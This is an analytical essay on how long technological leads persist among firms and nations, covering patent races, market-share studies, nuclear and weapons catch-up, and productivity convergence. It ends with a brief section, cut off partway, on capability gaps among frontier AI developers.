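In Gan's equation, the gap settles because a follower learns faster the further behind it falls. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) assumes the opposite. In its model, each innovation improves a product by one step. A follower one step behind can do research as cheaply as the leader, and it takes the lead if it succeeds. A follower two steps behind stops doing research because the cost is too high.

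Piazza and Zheng give two reasons why a follower's costs might rise with its distance from the leader. The latest product may incorporate several generations of the leader's patents, which a follower with only obsolete patents of its own cannot avoid. Knowledge may also take longer to spread when there is more of it to learn.

Piazza and Zheng use the steam engine to illustrate how patents can block later improvements. In 1769, James Watt patented the separate condenser, which made engines more efficient. Other engineers designed further improvements over the next thirty years, but Piazza and Zheng say the engineers could not bring them to market while the patent lasted, because their engines also needed a separate condenser.

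If a bigger lead deters followers, a leader has a reason to innovate even when a further improvement brings no extra profit. Followers still challenge a leader that is one step ahead, but they stop once it is two steps ahead. The leader then stops innovating too, and the industry makes no progress until patents expire or the knowledge leaks out. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, the standstill lasts 20 years on average.

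Piazza and Zheng also examined listed companies that, at some time between 1962 and 2018, had led one of ten industries with high research spending. Among firms with more than half the market, or at least ten years in the lead, research effort declined as their advantage grew. This fits the model, but it would also happen if leaders in mature industries had less left to discover. Mansfield's results suggest that, outside the drug industry, patents alone would rarely stop a follower. But he measured the cost of copying a single product, not of catching up after several generations.

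Both assumptions can hold in the same technology if a follower learns more from a leader that is moderately far ahead but cannot use knowledge that is too advanced. Suppose diffusion adds 0.2 × *G* × (1 − *G*/18) to the follower's speed, which peaks at a gap of 9 and disappears at 18. With the leader and the follower's own research unchanged, the follower now just keeps pace at two gaps, 6 and 12. A gap of 11 shrinks to 6, but a gap of 13 widens without limit because the follower can use less of the leader's knowledge each month. A single lucky breakthrough could then make a lead permanent in a technology where smaller leads erode.

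## How long leading firms have kept their technological lead

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that leading firms tend to stay in front for a long time. A rival view, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that new leaders keep displacing old ones. Sutton (2004) points out in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* that neither side had said what counts as a long time. If a typical leader stays in front for 20 years, each side can cite that as evidence for its own view.

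Much of the evidence concerns sales, which are easier to record than technology. Market share measures a technological lead only indirectly, because a firm can sell the most without having the best product. Studies that use patents, profits or product quality instead sometimes have different results for the same kind of industry.

### Japanese market leaders compared with chance

Sutton calculated how long leaders would last if nothing protected or undermined them, so that the gap between two firms changed only by chance, as in the coin-tossing game. He compared this benchmark with the market shares, from 1974 to 1999, of leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, cars, photocopiers and pocket calculators. He chose Japan partly because mergers, which can suddenly change market shares, were rare there. Only one merger in the 45 industries involved a leading firm.

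A large firm's market share moves by more percentage points in a year than a small firm's, so coin tosses of equal size would be a poor benchmark. Sutton found that the variance of these movements rises in proportion to the share, so a firm with four times the share has swings about twice as large. The square root of the share therefore fluctuates by about the same amount for every firm in an industry. Sutton also found that the movements of the top two firms were almost unrelated, except in four highly concentrated industries.

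Suppose the leader has 36% of a market and its share typically moves by 3 points a year, while the runner-up has 25% and its share typically moves by 2.5 points. The square roots of their shares are 6 and 5, and each typically changes by 0.25 a year. If these changes are random and independent, the runner-up has slightly less than a 40% chance of being ahead in at least one of the next 15 annual counts. An 11-point lead would therefore usually last 15 years even if the leader had no advantage from then on.

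Sutton made this kind of calculation for all 45 industries, using the actual gap between the top two firms and the size of the fluctuations in each industry. The table shows how many runners-up had passed the leader at least once.

| Years since the start of the count | Leaders passed by the runner-up | Number predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 |

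In 34 of the 45 industries, the runner-up had not passed the leader after 15 years. About 30 would be expected by chance alone, so chance could explain roughly nine tenths of the apparent persistence. The remaining difference could also be luck, since the 95% range under chance is about 26 to 36 industries.

The leaders may still have been better than their rivals. The calculation starts from the existing gap, which a firm may have built by making better products. But once the gap existed, most leaders would have stayed in front for 15 years even if nothing had widened or defended it.

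Some signs suggest that leaders had an advantage. Only two runners-up passed the leader for the first time between the fifth and fifteenth years, compared with the six or seven expected by chance. Sutton also repeated the count from other starting years. In two of the four counts, the number of leaders overtaken fell below the benchmark's 95% range, but the counts overlap, so they are not independent tests.

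A second test covers only the years after two firms had drawn level. In 18 industries, the top two firms crossed early enough for Sutton to divide the remaining years into two halves. If the firms were equally capable, there would be an even chance of another crossing in the second half, whatever the size of the fluctuations. Sutton would then expect a later crossing in nine industries, but he found only five such industries. If the firms were equally capable, the probability of five or fewer would be 4.8%.

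One explanation is that the firm that took the lead was often the better one, so it kept extending its lead. Sutton credits the economist Barry Nalebuff with comparing this to basketball, where the stronger of two tied teams is still more likely to lead from then on. Being ahead could also have helped the new leader directly. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the published version of *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, Sutton (2007) concludes that leaders in at least some industries lasted longer than they would have by chance. He does not claim that this holds for industries in general.

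### How rivals' responses changed the outcome

Sutton doubts that any single mechanism explains the extra persistence, because industries with similar features behaved very differently. Makers of cash registers and margarine both introduced new products rapidly. In cash registers, electronic machines replaced electromechanical ones, and computer networks then replaced those. Market shares were extremely volatile, as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers' shares hardly changed, because rivals quickly copied every successful new variety.

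The margarine makers show that the spread of technology between firms can preserve their ranking as well as erode a lead. If the leader quickly copies a follower's improvements, the follower has no time to win customers with them.

Ease of copying doesn't fully explain the difference either. In the late 1970s, Japanese brewers competed by introducing new bottles, cans and oddly shaped plastic containers, in what the industry called the packaging wars, and their market shares stayed stable. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, introduced a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Kirin, the market leader, eventually launched one too, but it sold less than Asahi's over the next decade.

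Sutton suggests that the brewers responded differently because they had different expectations about which innovations would succeed. Outside researchers cannot easily observe these expectations, so it is hard to predict from an industry's technology or structure whether its leader will stay ahead.

The pattern can also change within one industry. In photocopiers, an innovative firm that was third in 1974 gradually caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for about 15 years. In colour film, the leader first took market share from its nearest rival, and then both firms' shares stabilised. In pocket calculators, the top two firms both stepped up their innovation and grew at the expense of all the others, while the gap between the two changed little.

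### Whether leads are shorter in high-technology industries

During the 1990s, many management researchers believed that faster innovation was making it harder for firms to stay ahead, especially in high-technology industries. Vaaler and McNamara (2010) tested this in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, using data from 1978 to 1997 on 2,309 American businesses in 31 industries that spent an unusually large share of their sales on research.

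The businesses with the highest sales were no more likely to lose first place at the end of the period than at the beginning, and no more likely to lose it than sales leaders in other industries. Vaaler and McNamara also did not find that businesses in research-intensive industries closed down or left the market more often.

Profits were less durable than sales leadership. The estimates imply that a business in an ordinary industry with a return on assets 10 percentage points above the average would keep about 1.3 points of that advantage after five years. In research-intensive industries, it would keep about 1.8 points. Some of the decline reflects luck rather than erosion, because an exceptionally profitable year is often partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

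By contrast, the most profitable businesses in research-intensive industries, those with returns more than two standard deviations above their industry's average, became less likely to stay in that group. In 1978 such a business had a 73.5% chance of remaining for another year. The chance fell to 47.1% ten years later and 31.4% by the end of the period. A typical stay in the group would last almost four years if the 1978 rate held constant, but only about a year and a half at the final rate.

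This trend comes from only 218 annual observations. Vaaler and McNamara found no significant trend among even more profitable businesses, those more than three standard deviations above average, but they had only 50 observations of them. A business could also leave the top group and still be very profitable. An earlier study of 6,772 companies in 40 industries, by Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli, also found that superior performance had become harder to sustain.

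A firm can lead in sales for longer than it keeps its high profits, because a rival can come close enough to force it to cut prices without passing it. In that case, the lead would appear to
persist in a study of sales ranks but erode in a study of profits.

The length of a study also affects how persistent leadership appears. Suppose a leader has a 95% chance of keeping its position each year. Its chance of leading without interruption is then 77% for five years, 28% for 25 years and 8% for 50 years. A five-year study would therefore show mostly persistence and a 50-year study mostly turnover, even though leadership is equally secure in both.

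Patent records cover a longer period than most sales data. In US patents since 1890 from 284 of the largest American and European industrial firms, followers caught up fastest in the fields that were advancing fastest. Leaders still tended to keep part of their advantage during these periods of rapid progress. The group of leading firms changed more substantially only over longer periods.

### Whether technological leaders keep innovating

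Sales and profits are weak evidence of who is driving the technology forward. Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli (2015), in *An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation*, measured technological leads more directly, using 1,818 products that 265 firms launched between 1990 and 1999. The products were hubs, switches and routers, three kinds of equipment for office and campus computer networks. Hubs, the simplest, linked computers together. Routers, the most complex, worked out the best path for data. Switches were initially between the two in complexity.

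Fontana and colleagues first estimated how a product's price depended on its technical features. They then used each product's predicted price as a measure of its quality. They defined a firm's distance from the technological frontier as the gap in quality between its best new product and the best new product from any firm that year.

They then compared firms that entered a market closer to the frontier than average with firms that entered further from it. The table shows how likely a firm that launched a product one year was to launch another the next.

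| Product | Firms that entered near the frontier | Firms that entered further away |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 49% | 40% |
| Switches | 53% | 44% |
| Routers | 63% | 53% |

Fontana and Vezzulli (2016) report in *Technological leadership and persistence in product innovation in the Local Area Network* that firms closer to the technological frontier were more likely to launch another product, even after controlling for firm size, age and patents. The relationship also held after controlling for research spending relative to firm size, so higher research spending doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

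The pattern doesn't show that the gap grew, though it resembles increasing dominance, because a firm that launches several minor variants can fall behind a rival that launches one much better product. Fontana and colleagues say they did not study whether the leaders stayed in the lead.

Studies of patents also find that a few firms innovate repeatedly while most do so only occasionally. Fontana and colleagues describe work from 1997 by Paul Geroski and co-authors, who found a threshold at about five patents. Firms with at least that many were roughly twice as likely to keep patenting for more than three years as firms with four. This could be a sign of compounding, or the firms with more patents could have had larger or better laboratories all along.

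In other industries, firms that were behind seem to have tried harder. Josh Lerner found in a 1997 study of disk drives that firms trailing the leader were the most likely to improve their products. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, describe Lerner's results as support for Reinganum's model of patent races. Tarun Khanna found in a 1995 study of high-end mainframe computers that designers behaved as if they were racing when they competed at the frontier.

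In work published in 1994, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found that drug companies' research investments were only weakly related to those of their rivals. Several firms may work on the same disease because a scientific discovery has made it more promising, not because they are reacting to one another. An increase in research spending across an industry is therefore weak evidence of a race.

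### When almost nothing but luck separates winner and loser

It is hard to tell whether a lead helps a firm or whether better firms tend to lead. To separate these explanations, Thompson and Kuhn studied patent races that ended in a near-tie. In the most famous example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell received it.

Patent races are usually invisible, because the loser never gets the disputed patent. But the US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm may apply for the same invention without knowing it has already lost. The examiner then rejects the overlapping parts of the second application, citing the earlier one as the reason. Thompson and Kuhn used software to search more than four million patent examination documents for such rejections. They counted two applications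 as a race if the firms had filed them within 18 months of each other.

By this definition, 10% to 11% of patents were in races. The share was highest in computing, at about 16%, and lowest in biotechnology, at about 5%. Biotechnology patents are generally easier to enforce, and Thompson and Kuhn suggest that firms may avoid a race if losing would leave them unable to continue.

To measure the effect of winning, one study compared firms that had filed for patents within six months of each other. With so short a gap, an attorney's illness could decide who filed first. The winners and losers had similar sales, assets and numbers of employees. Among the 100 firms with the most patents in the sample, the winning records closely resembled the results of repeated coin tosses, with even fewer extreme records than tosses would produce.

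Thompson and Kuhn found that firms that won a patent race were 11% more likely than the losers to do further research that built on the winning patent, and did 14% more of it in total. They measured this by counting how often each firm's later patents cited the winning one. The wording of the winners' later patents suggests that they also stayed closer to the original invention. The losers seem to have moved into neighbouring areas to avoid the winner's patent.

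About two thirds of those who lost a race still received a patent, though usually a narrower one. The rest abandoned their applications, and losers did so almost three times as often as winners (MIT Sloan, 2020). The abandoned projects were probably the weaker ones, so leaving them out makes the remaining losers look better, and the true effect of winning may be larger than 14%.

Even so, this form of compounding looks weak. Suppose the two firms race again in the same area, the previous winner does 14% more research than the loser, and each firm's chance of success is proportional to its research, as in the memoryless race. The previous winner would then win 53% of the time instead of 50%. Its chance of winning five more races in a row would be 4.3%, compared with 3.1% for a firm with no advantage.

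Thompson and Kuhn found no effect of winning a single race on a firm's total research spending or profits. Large firms take part in many races at once and win about half of the close ones, so their gains and losses largely cancel out. A small firm with only one project has no other races to offset a loss, so losing could matter much more.

The study also leaves out races in which one firm gave up before applying for a patent, so it cannot show how common epsilon-preemption is. It does show that many rivals keep going until late in the race. Because the winner gained a legal right to exclude the loser, the effect could be different for technologies that firms protect mainly by secrecy.

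### Whether pioneers win

Firms that enter a market first can protect their position by learning before anyone else, securing scarce resources such as good locations, and signing up customers who then find it hard to switch. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites a 1997 review in which 54 of 66 statistical tests of early entry favoured first movers. Tests that measured success by market share were more likely to show an advantage.

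The count may exaggerate the advantage if the tests left out pioneers that had failed. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis made this objection in 1993. Suppose 100 firms each pioneer a different product. Half of them fail, and the other half hold an average of 30% of their markets. A researcher who surveys only the survivors will find an average share of 30%, although the average for all 100 is 15%.

The error gets worse if the researcher treats the oldest surviving firm in each market as its pioneer. If the real pioneer has failed, the oldest survivor is a follower that overtook it, and the researcher counts the follower's success as evidence that pioneers win.

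Gomez and colleagues studied the mobile phone industry, where they could identify the first movers precisely. They followed 65 operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, as the number of customers grew rapidly and operators moved from second-generation to third-generation networks.

Rapid market growth reduced the first movers' market shares, which can happen even if they lose no customers. Suppose a first mover has 60 customers and its rival has 40, and the two share all new customers equally. If the market grows by 3% a year, the first mover's share falls from 60% to 59% in five years. If it grows by 30% a year, the share falls to 53%. In both cases the first mover has 20 more customers than its rival, but those 20 are a much smaller part of the total in the fast-growing market.

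A change in network technology reduced first movers' market shares and profits. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a change makes some of the leader's experience obsolete and lets later entrants compete on new terms. Leaders also tend to look for improvements close to what they already know. British Telecom, for example, concentrated on fixed telephones and gave too little attention to mobile ones.

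### When the technology changes

The mobile phone industry's earlier move from analog to digital technology, in the early 1990s, had a similar effect on handset makers. They could not predict which new features would become standard. Giachetti and Balzano (2026) report that firms that were slow to understand the change lost ground.

Researchers disagree about why leaders have trouble with such changes. Clayton Christensen, drawing largely on disk drives, argued that leaders pay too much attention to their best customers. These customers wanted drives with more capacity and had little use for the smaller drives that newer firms were selling to makers of smaller computers. But established products can improve beyond what most buyers need. As Vaaler and McNamara summarise the argument, newcomers can then win those buyers with something cheaper that does the same job.

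Mitsuru Igami later used an economic model of the disk-drive industry to study why established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of drives. He attributed much of the delay to the replacement effect, meaning that new drives would have taken sales from the firms' old ones. If he is right, a leader may have good reason to wait even when it understands the new technology.

A third explanation applies even when a leader wants to adopt the new design. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that firms organise their engineers around the parts of an existing product. At a fan maker, one team may work on the motor and another on the blades, and both get used to solving the problems that arise between those parts. If a rival rearranges the same parts into a new design, the leader recognises every part but may not realise how much of its knowledge about fitting them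 together is out of date.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the replacement effect is the main obstacle, a leader should move quickly once a rival is about to take its sales anyway. If the problem is how the firm organises its knowledge, the leader may try just as hard as its rivals and still produce a worse product.

Disk drives became a famous case because the industry's leaders lost their lead so often, which makes them a poor guide to how often leaders do so in general. In the 45 Japanese industries Sutton studied, no new entrant overtook the market leader during the study period, even though the sample included cash registers, cameras, calculators and photocopiers. The only firms that overtook a leader were already established in the industry.

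Leaders can also carry an advantage into a new technology if it is close enough to the old one. Fontana and colleagues studied network equipment firms that made more than one kind of product. Firms closer to the frontier in hubs were more likely to keep launching switches, which were somewhat more complex, and firms closer to the frontier in switches were more likely to keep launching routers. But a strong position in hubs did not make a firm more likely to keep launching routers, which were two steps up in complexity.

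## How long countries have kept leads in weapons and productivity

Governments have more reason than firms to keep going when they fall behind, because the second country to build a nuclear bomb can still use it to deter the first, while the firm that comes second in a patent race may earn nothing. During the Cold War, when one superpower built a major weapon, the other usually matched it within five years, and sometimes within months. National leads in productivity have lasted much longer.

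### How far behind the second country was

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of such projects for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, summarises the typical lead as a few months to a few years. The table below gives dates for such projects and for the all-big-gun battleship, which Britain introduced with HMS Dreadnought.

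| Project | First country | Second country | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Fission bomb tested | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb tested | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Long-range missile flown over its full range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
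| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953, only nine months after the American hydrogen bomb. But Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that most of its power came from fission, and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came two years later. For long-range missiles, even which country came first depends on the definition. Bostrom counted missiles in service rather than test flights, so he put the United States first, in 1959, and the Soviet Union second, in 1960.

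The lags are also short because they describe only the nearest rival. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19. A list of successful followers also makes catching up look easier than it was, because it leaves out the countries that failed. *Some examples of technology timelines* counts 34 countries that attempted to get a nuclear bomb and nine that succeeded.

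The order in which followers caught up could change from one weapon to the next. China tested a fission bomb four years after France, but it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year before France did.

### What the Soviet Union gained by spying

The first Soviet bomb was a near copy of the American plutonium bomb. Its builders worked from detailed descriptions that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from inside the American project, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

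Fuchs was one of several spies, who together sent thousands of pages of documents. Ord reports that estimates of the time this saved the Soviets are often between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the Soviets learned from spies in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they would otherwise have learned in August 1945. David Holloway, another historian of the Soviet project, believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

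The date of a later Soviet test also fits an estimate of one to two years. In September 1951, two years after testing the copy, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design. The designers would probably have finished it sooner if they had not built the copy first, so copying is unlikely to have saved much more than two years of design work.

American scientists' forecasts were also too late by roughly the time that spying is thought to have saved the Soviet Union. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might need six years to build a bomb. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted five. Both forecasts pointed to 1951, two years after the first Soviet test in 1949, and the forecasters did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. The match may be partly luck, since they also had to guess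 at Soviet industry and uranium supplies.

Stolen designs did not speed up every stage of the Soviet bomb project. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The Soviets achieved theirs on 25 December 1946, by the Nuclear Museum's account, and tested a bomb 32 months later. They already knew how the bomb worked, but they still had to produce the plutonium, and their first production reactor did not run satisfactorily until autumn 1948. Uranium was also scarce. According to Ord, uranium seized in Germany let the Soviets start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier, which may have saved them as much time as spying did, by some of the lower estimates.

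### What it was worth to know that a bomb would work

Before 1945, a government that funded a bomb project risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Ord compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, and Stalin then ordered an all-out effort.

The secrecy itself had revealed some of this knowledge earlier. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet one, according to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books.

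Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could work, but nobody can say how many months this saved the Soviets, because it mainly affected how much Stalin was willing to spend. A project with 50 people could have continued for many years without producing a bomb. Even with proof, stolen plans and full political support, the Soviets took four years from Hiroshima to their own test. The Americans had taken less than three years from September 1942, when their government fully committed itself. But the war had devastated the Soviet Union, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long imitation takes in better conditions.

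### Why the American monopoly did not become permanent

For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks whether this gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The United States did not use its lead to dominate them, partly because it couldn't and partly because its leaders chose not to.

The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. According to declassified government figures, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. It therefore added about 70% of the 1949 arsenal in the year it lost the monopoly.

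In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide points out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

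American leaders also had moral and political objections to starting such a war. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. In April 1950, the National Security Council paper NSC 68 rejected a preventive attack, arguing that many Americans would find it repugnant and that an atomic attack alone would probably not force the Soviet government to give in.

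This inability was partly a result of choice. The United States demobilised most of its forces after 1945 and made bombs slowly. If it had kept spending at wartime rates, it could have had many more bombs by 1947. It would still have had to stop the Soviets from rebuilding their laboratories, which might have meant occupying the largest country in the world. The government would have had to start at once to build a large arsenal before the monopoly ended, and nobody knows whether even that arsenal would have been enough.

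### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a country can add them to its forces without changing how most soldiers fight, so the main obstacle for a rich country that wants them is financial.

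Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to learn a new way of fighting. Pilots, deck crews, maintenance teams and escort ships have to work together. When carriers were new, officers who had built their careers on battleships also had to give up some influence. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the American and Japanese navies used it better before and during the Second World War. Few countries have mastered carrier warfare since.

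On this view, a lead lasts longest when rivals must change their organisations as well as spend money. A country can also lead in inventing a weapon but then fall behind in using it. Horowitz thought the hardware itself was usually not very hard to copy, a claim later critics disputed.

### Whether modern weapons are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. Imperial Germany quickly built battleships comparable to the Dreadnought. Japan bought British warships, studied them and improved on them. In 1913 a British shipyard delivered the battlecruiser Kongō to Japan, and Japanese yards then built three more of the same class.

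Modern weapons have many more parts that can interfere with one another. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred components can form about 125,000 pairs, but 300,000 can form 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 stealth fighter has 1.7 million.

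Gilli and Gilli identify two obstacles to imitation. First, a country needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced staff before it can use a foreign design. Firms also need this absorptive capacity, but modern weapons require so much specialised equipment that a country cannot simply convert its car factories, as several countries did in the world wars. Second, engineers learn much of what they know through practice and never write it down, so a spy cannot steal it.

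The Soviet Union met the first obstacle after the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, gave it information about how the United States made quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. The margin for error can be tiny. On one American stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it easier to detect.

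China's jet engines remained poor despite its access to foreign investment, trade and a great deal of stolen data. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Gilli used this to answer political scientists who think a determined country can always catch up, since money and determination cannot replace years of practice.

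The dates support the claim that followers now take longer. The F-22 entered service in December 2005 and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017, a lag of almost 12 years. Germany took less than three years to respond to the Dreadnought. But leaders have become slower too. Britain designed and built the Dreadnought in about two years, while the F-22 entered service 15 years after its prototype first flew. Relative to the time the leader needed, China's lag was shorter than Germany's. Two weapons are too few to show whether imitation has become harder than innovation or both have become slower.

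### What changed by 2025

China has since made progress on some of the weaknesses that Gilli and Gilli described. In 2021 it displayed J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in flight, before the United States had publicly shown a comparable fighter. American officials said a few months later that their own experimental aircraft had been flying in secret for years, so the order in which the aircraft appeared in public does not show which country was ahead.

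American officials told Reuters that Pakistani pilots in Chinese-made J-10 fighters shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales in May 2025. The battle shows that a country can threaten an advanced aircraft without being able to copy it. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* goes further and presents the fighting as a sign that Chinese military technology has caught up with the West's or even surpassed it. One battle is too little evidence for that, since the result also depended on missiles, radar, training and tactics, and the J-10 is not a stealth fighter.

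Sims, Lee and Lee (2025) look beyond individual weapons in *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* and argue that measures of national power should include technologies such as AI and 5G mobile networks. A country can be behind in jet engines and ahead in other fields, so whether it has caught up depends partly on how much weight each field gets.

Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up with the United States given time and effort. The progress since 2019 is compatible with this, but that progress makes the American lead look less secure than the title of Gilli and Gilli's article suggested.

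### The advantages of backwardness

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a country that industrialises late has an advantage because it can adopt the latest machinery without paying to invent it. The further behind a country is, the more it can gain by adopting existing technology, so its industry may grow in a sudden spurt once it starts. Latecomers also found substitutes for what they lacked. German banks financed large factories that private savers could not have paid for, and in Russia, where banks were weaker, the state provided the financing.

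Moses Abramovitz showed in 1986 that less productive countries don't automatically catch up. In 15 industrial countries, average output per hour of work fell from 77% of the American level in 1870 to 46% in 1950, then recovered to 75% by 1979. The American lead grew over the first 80 years even though the other countries had American methods to copy.

Abramovitz attributed this to what he called social capability, which includes education, the ability to run large firms, and political and financial institutions. A technology also has to suit the country that adopts it. American methods of mass production worked best with a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials, which European countries lacked before 1914. After the Second World War, freer trade gave European firms larger markets, so they could make better use of American firms' knowledge. In the gap equation, a follower's diffusion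 rate can change with its institutions and markets.

The sample makes catch-up look more common than it is. Bradford De Long pointed out in 1988 that studies using such data had included countries because they were rich by the late twentieth century. When he instead chose countries that had seemed promising in 1870, adding Argentina, Chile and Portugal among others, most of the evidence that poorer countries had caught up disappeared.

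### When mastery of the old technology holds a leader back

A follower can also overtake the leader. In 1993 Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed a model in which a country loses its lead because it is so good at the old technology.

Suppose a worker using the old technology makes 10 units a day in the leading country and 5 in the follower, which has less experience with it. Wages match output, so they are 10 and 5. A new technology appears that lets a worker make 7 units a day at first and 15 once the country has gained experience with it.

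| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | 10 | 5 |
| Output per worker with the new technology at first | 7 | 7 |
| Initial profit per worker from switching | −3 | 2 |
| Output per worker after each country's choice | 10 | 15 |

Firms in the leading country would lose 3 per worker by switching to the new technology, so they keep the old one. Firms in the follower country gain 2 per worker and switch, and their country eventually becomes more productive than the leader. The leader's firms could accept losses for a few years to gain experience, but in this model what one firm learns spreads to every other firm in the country, so each would prefer that another firm take the losses.

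The leader keeps its position if the new technology is better from the start, or if experience with the old one carries over. If the new technology started at 11 units, for example, firms in both countries would adopt it at once. When the leader fails to switch, the problem resembles the replacement effect, except that the obstacle is high wages rather than existing profits. A government could subsidise the switch, but it would have to know which new technology would improve.

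*Industrial leadership in science-based Industries* (Fatas-Villafranca, Jarne and Sanchez-Choliz, 2009) offers another explanation for changes of leadership, in which countries compete through their universities. Firms need scientists to improve their technology, and universities differ in how quickly they train more of them when industry needs them. As in the gap equation, a follower learns less from the leader as it gets closer, so it can overtake the leader only if its firms are better at research or it has more scientists. Fatas-Villafranca and colleagues found that leadership was more likely to change hands when scientists could move abroad, because scientists who move strengthen the country that receives them.

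### Why short lags add up to a lasting advantage

Some national advantages have lasted for centuries. A 2010 study by Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong compared the farming, transport, communication, industrial and military technologies that people used in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, AD 1 and 1500. Places with more advanced technology in 1500 tend to have higher incomes now. Incomes are more closely related to the technology that people's ancestors had than to the technology once used where those people now live.

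The pattern has large exceptions. China was close to western Europe in technology in 1500 but far poorer by the twentieth century. Conquest, colonisation and differences in institutions could also explain part of the relationship. Comin, Easterly and Gong thought the evidence best fitted a form of compounding in which each technology a society adopts makes the next one easier to adopt. For example, a society that already has metalworking and writing will find it easier to take up printing.

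A country can keep an advantage even if each of its leads is temporary. Suppose it introduces an important weapon every five years, and its rival matches each one four years later. Then 80% of the time, the country has a weapon its rival lacks, and this can continue for as long as it keeps innovating.

A country can also keep up in a few projects without keeping up in general. The Soviet Union concentrated its best scientists and scarce materials on bombs and rockets, and it put the first satellite into orbit. But the economist Angus Maddison estimated that its output per person was about 30% of the American level in both 1950 and 1990. Average productivity depends on thousands of technologies in farms, shops and factories, too many for any government to run a crash programme for each.

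This eventually affects weapons too, because modern weapons depend on many industries. The think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the Soviet Union never matched America in technology overall, but that China might, because its technology was advancing as fast as its economy.

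## How large the leads among frontier AI developers are and what moves them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. According to measurements published in 2026, the leading American developers are within about three months of one another. The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. These figures compare released models, so they leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

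### The leading American companies

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 1.2 points represents about one month of progress.

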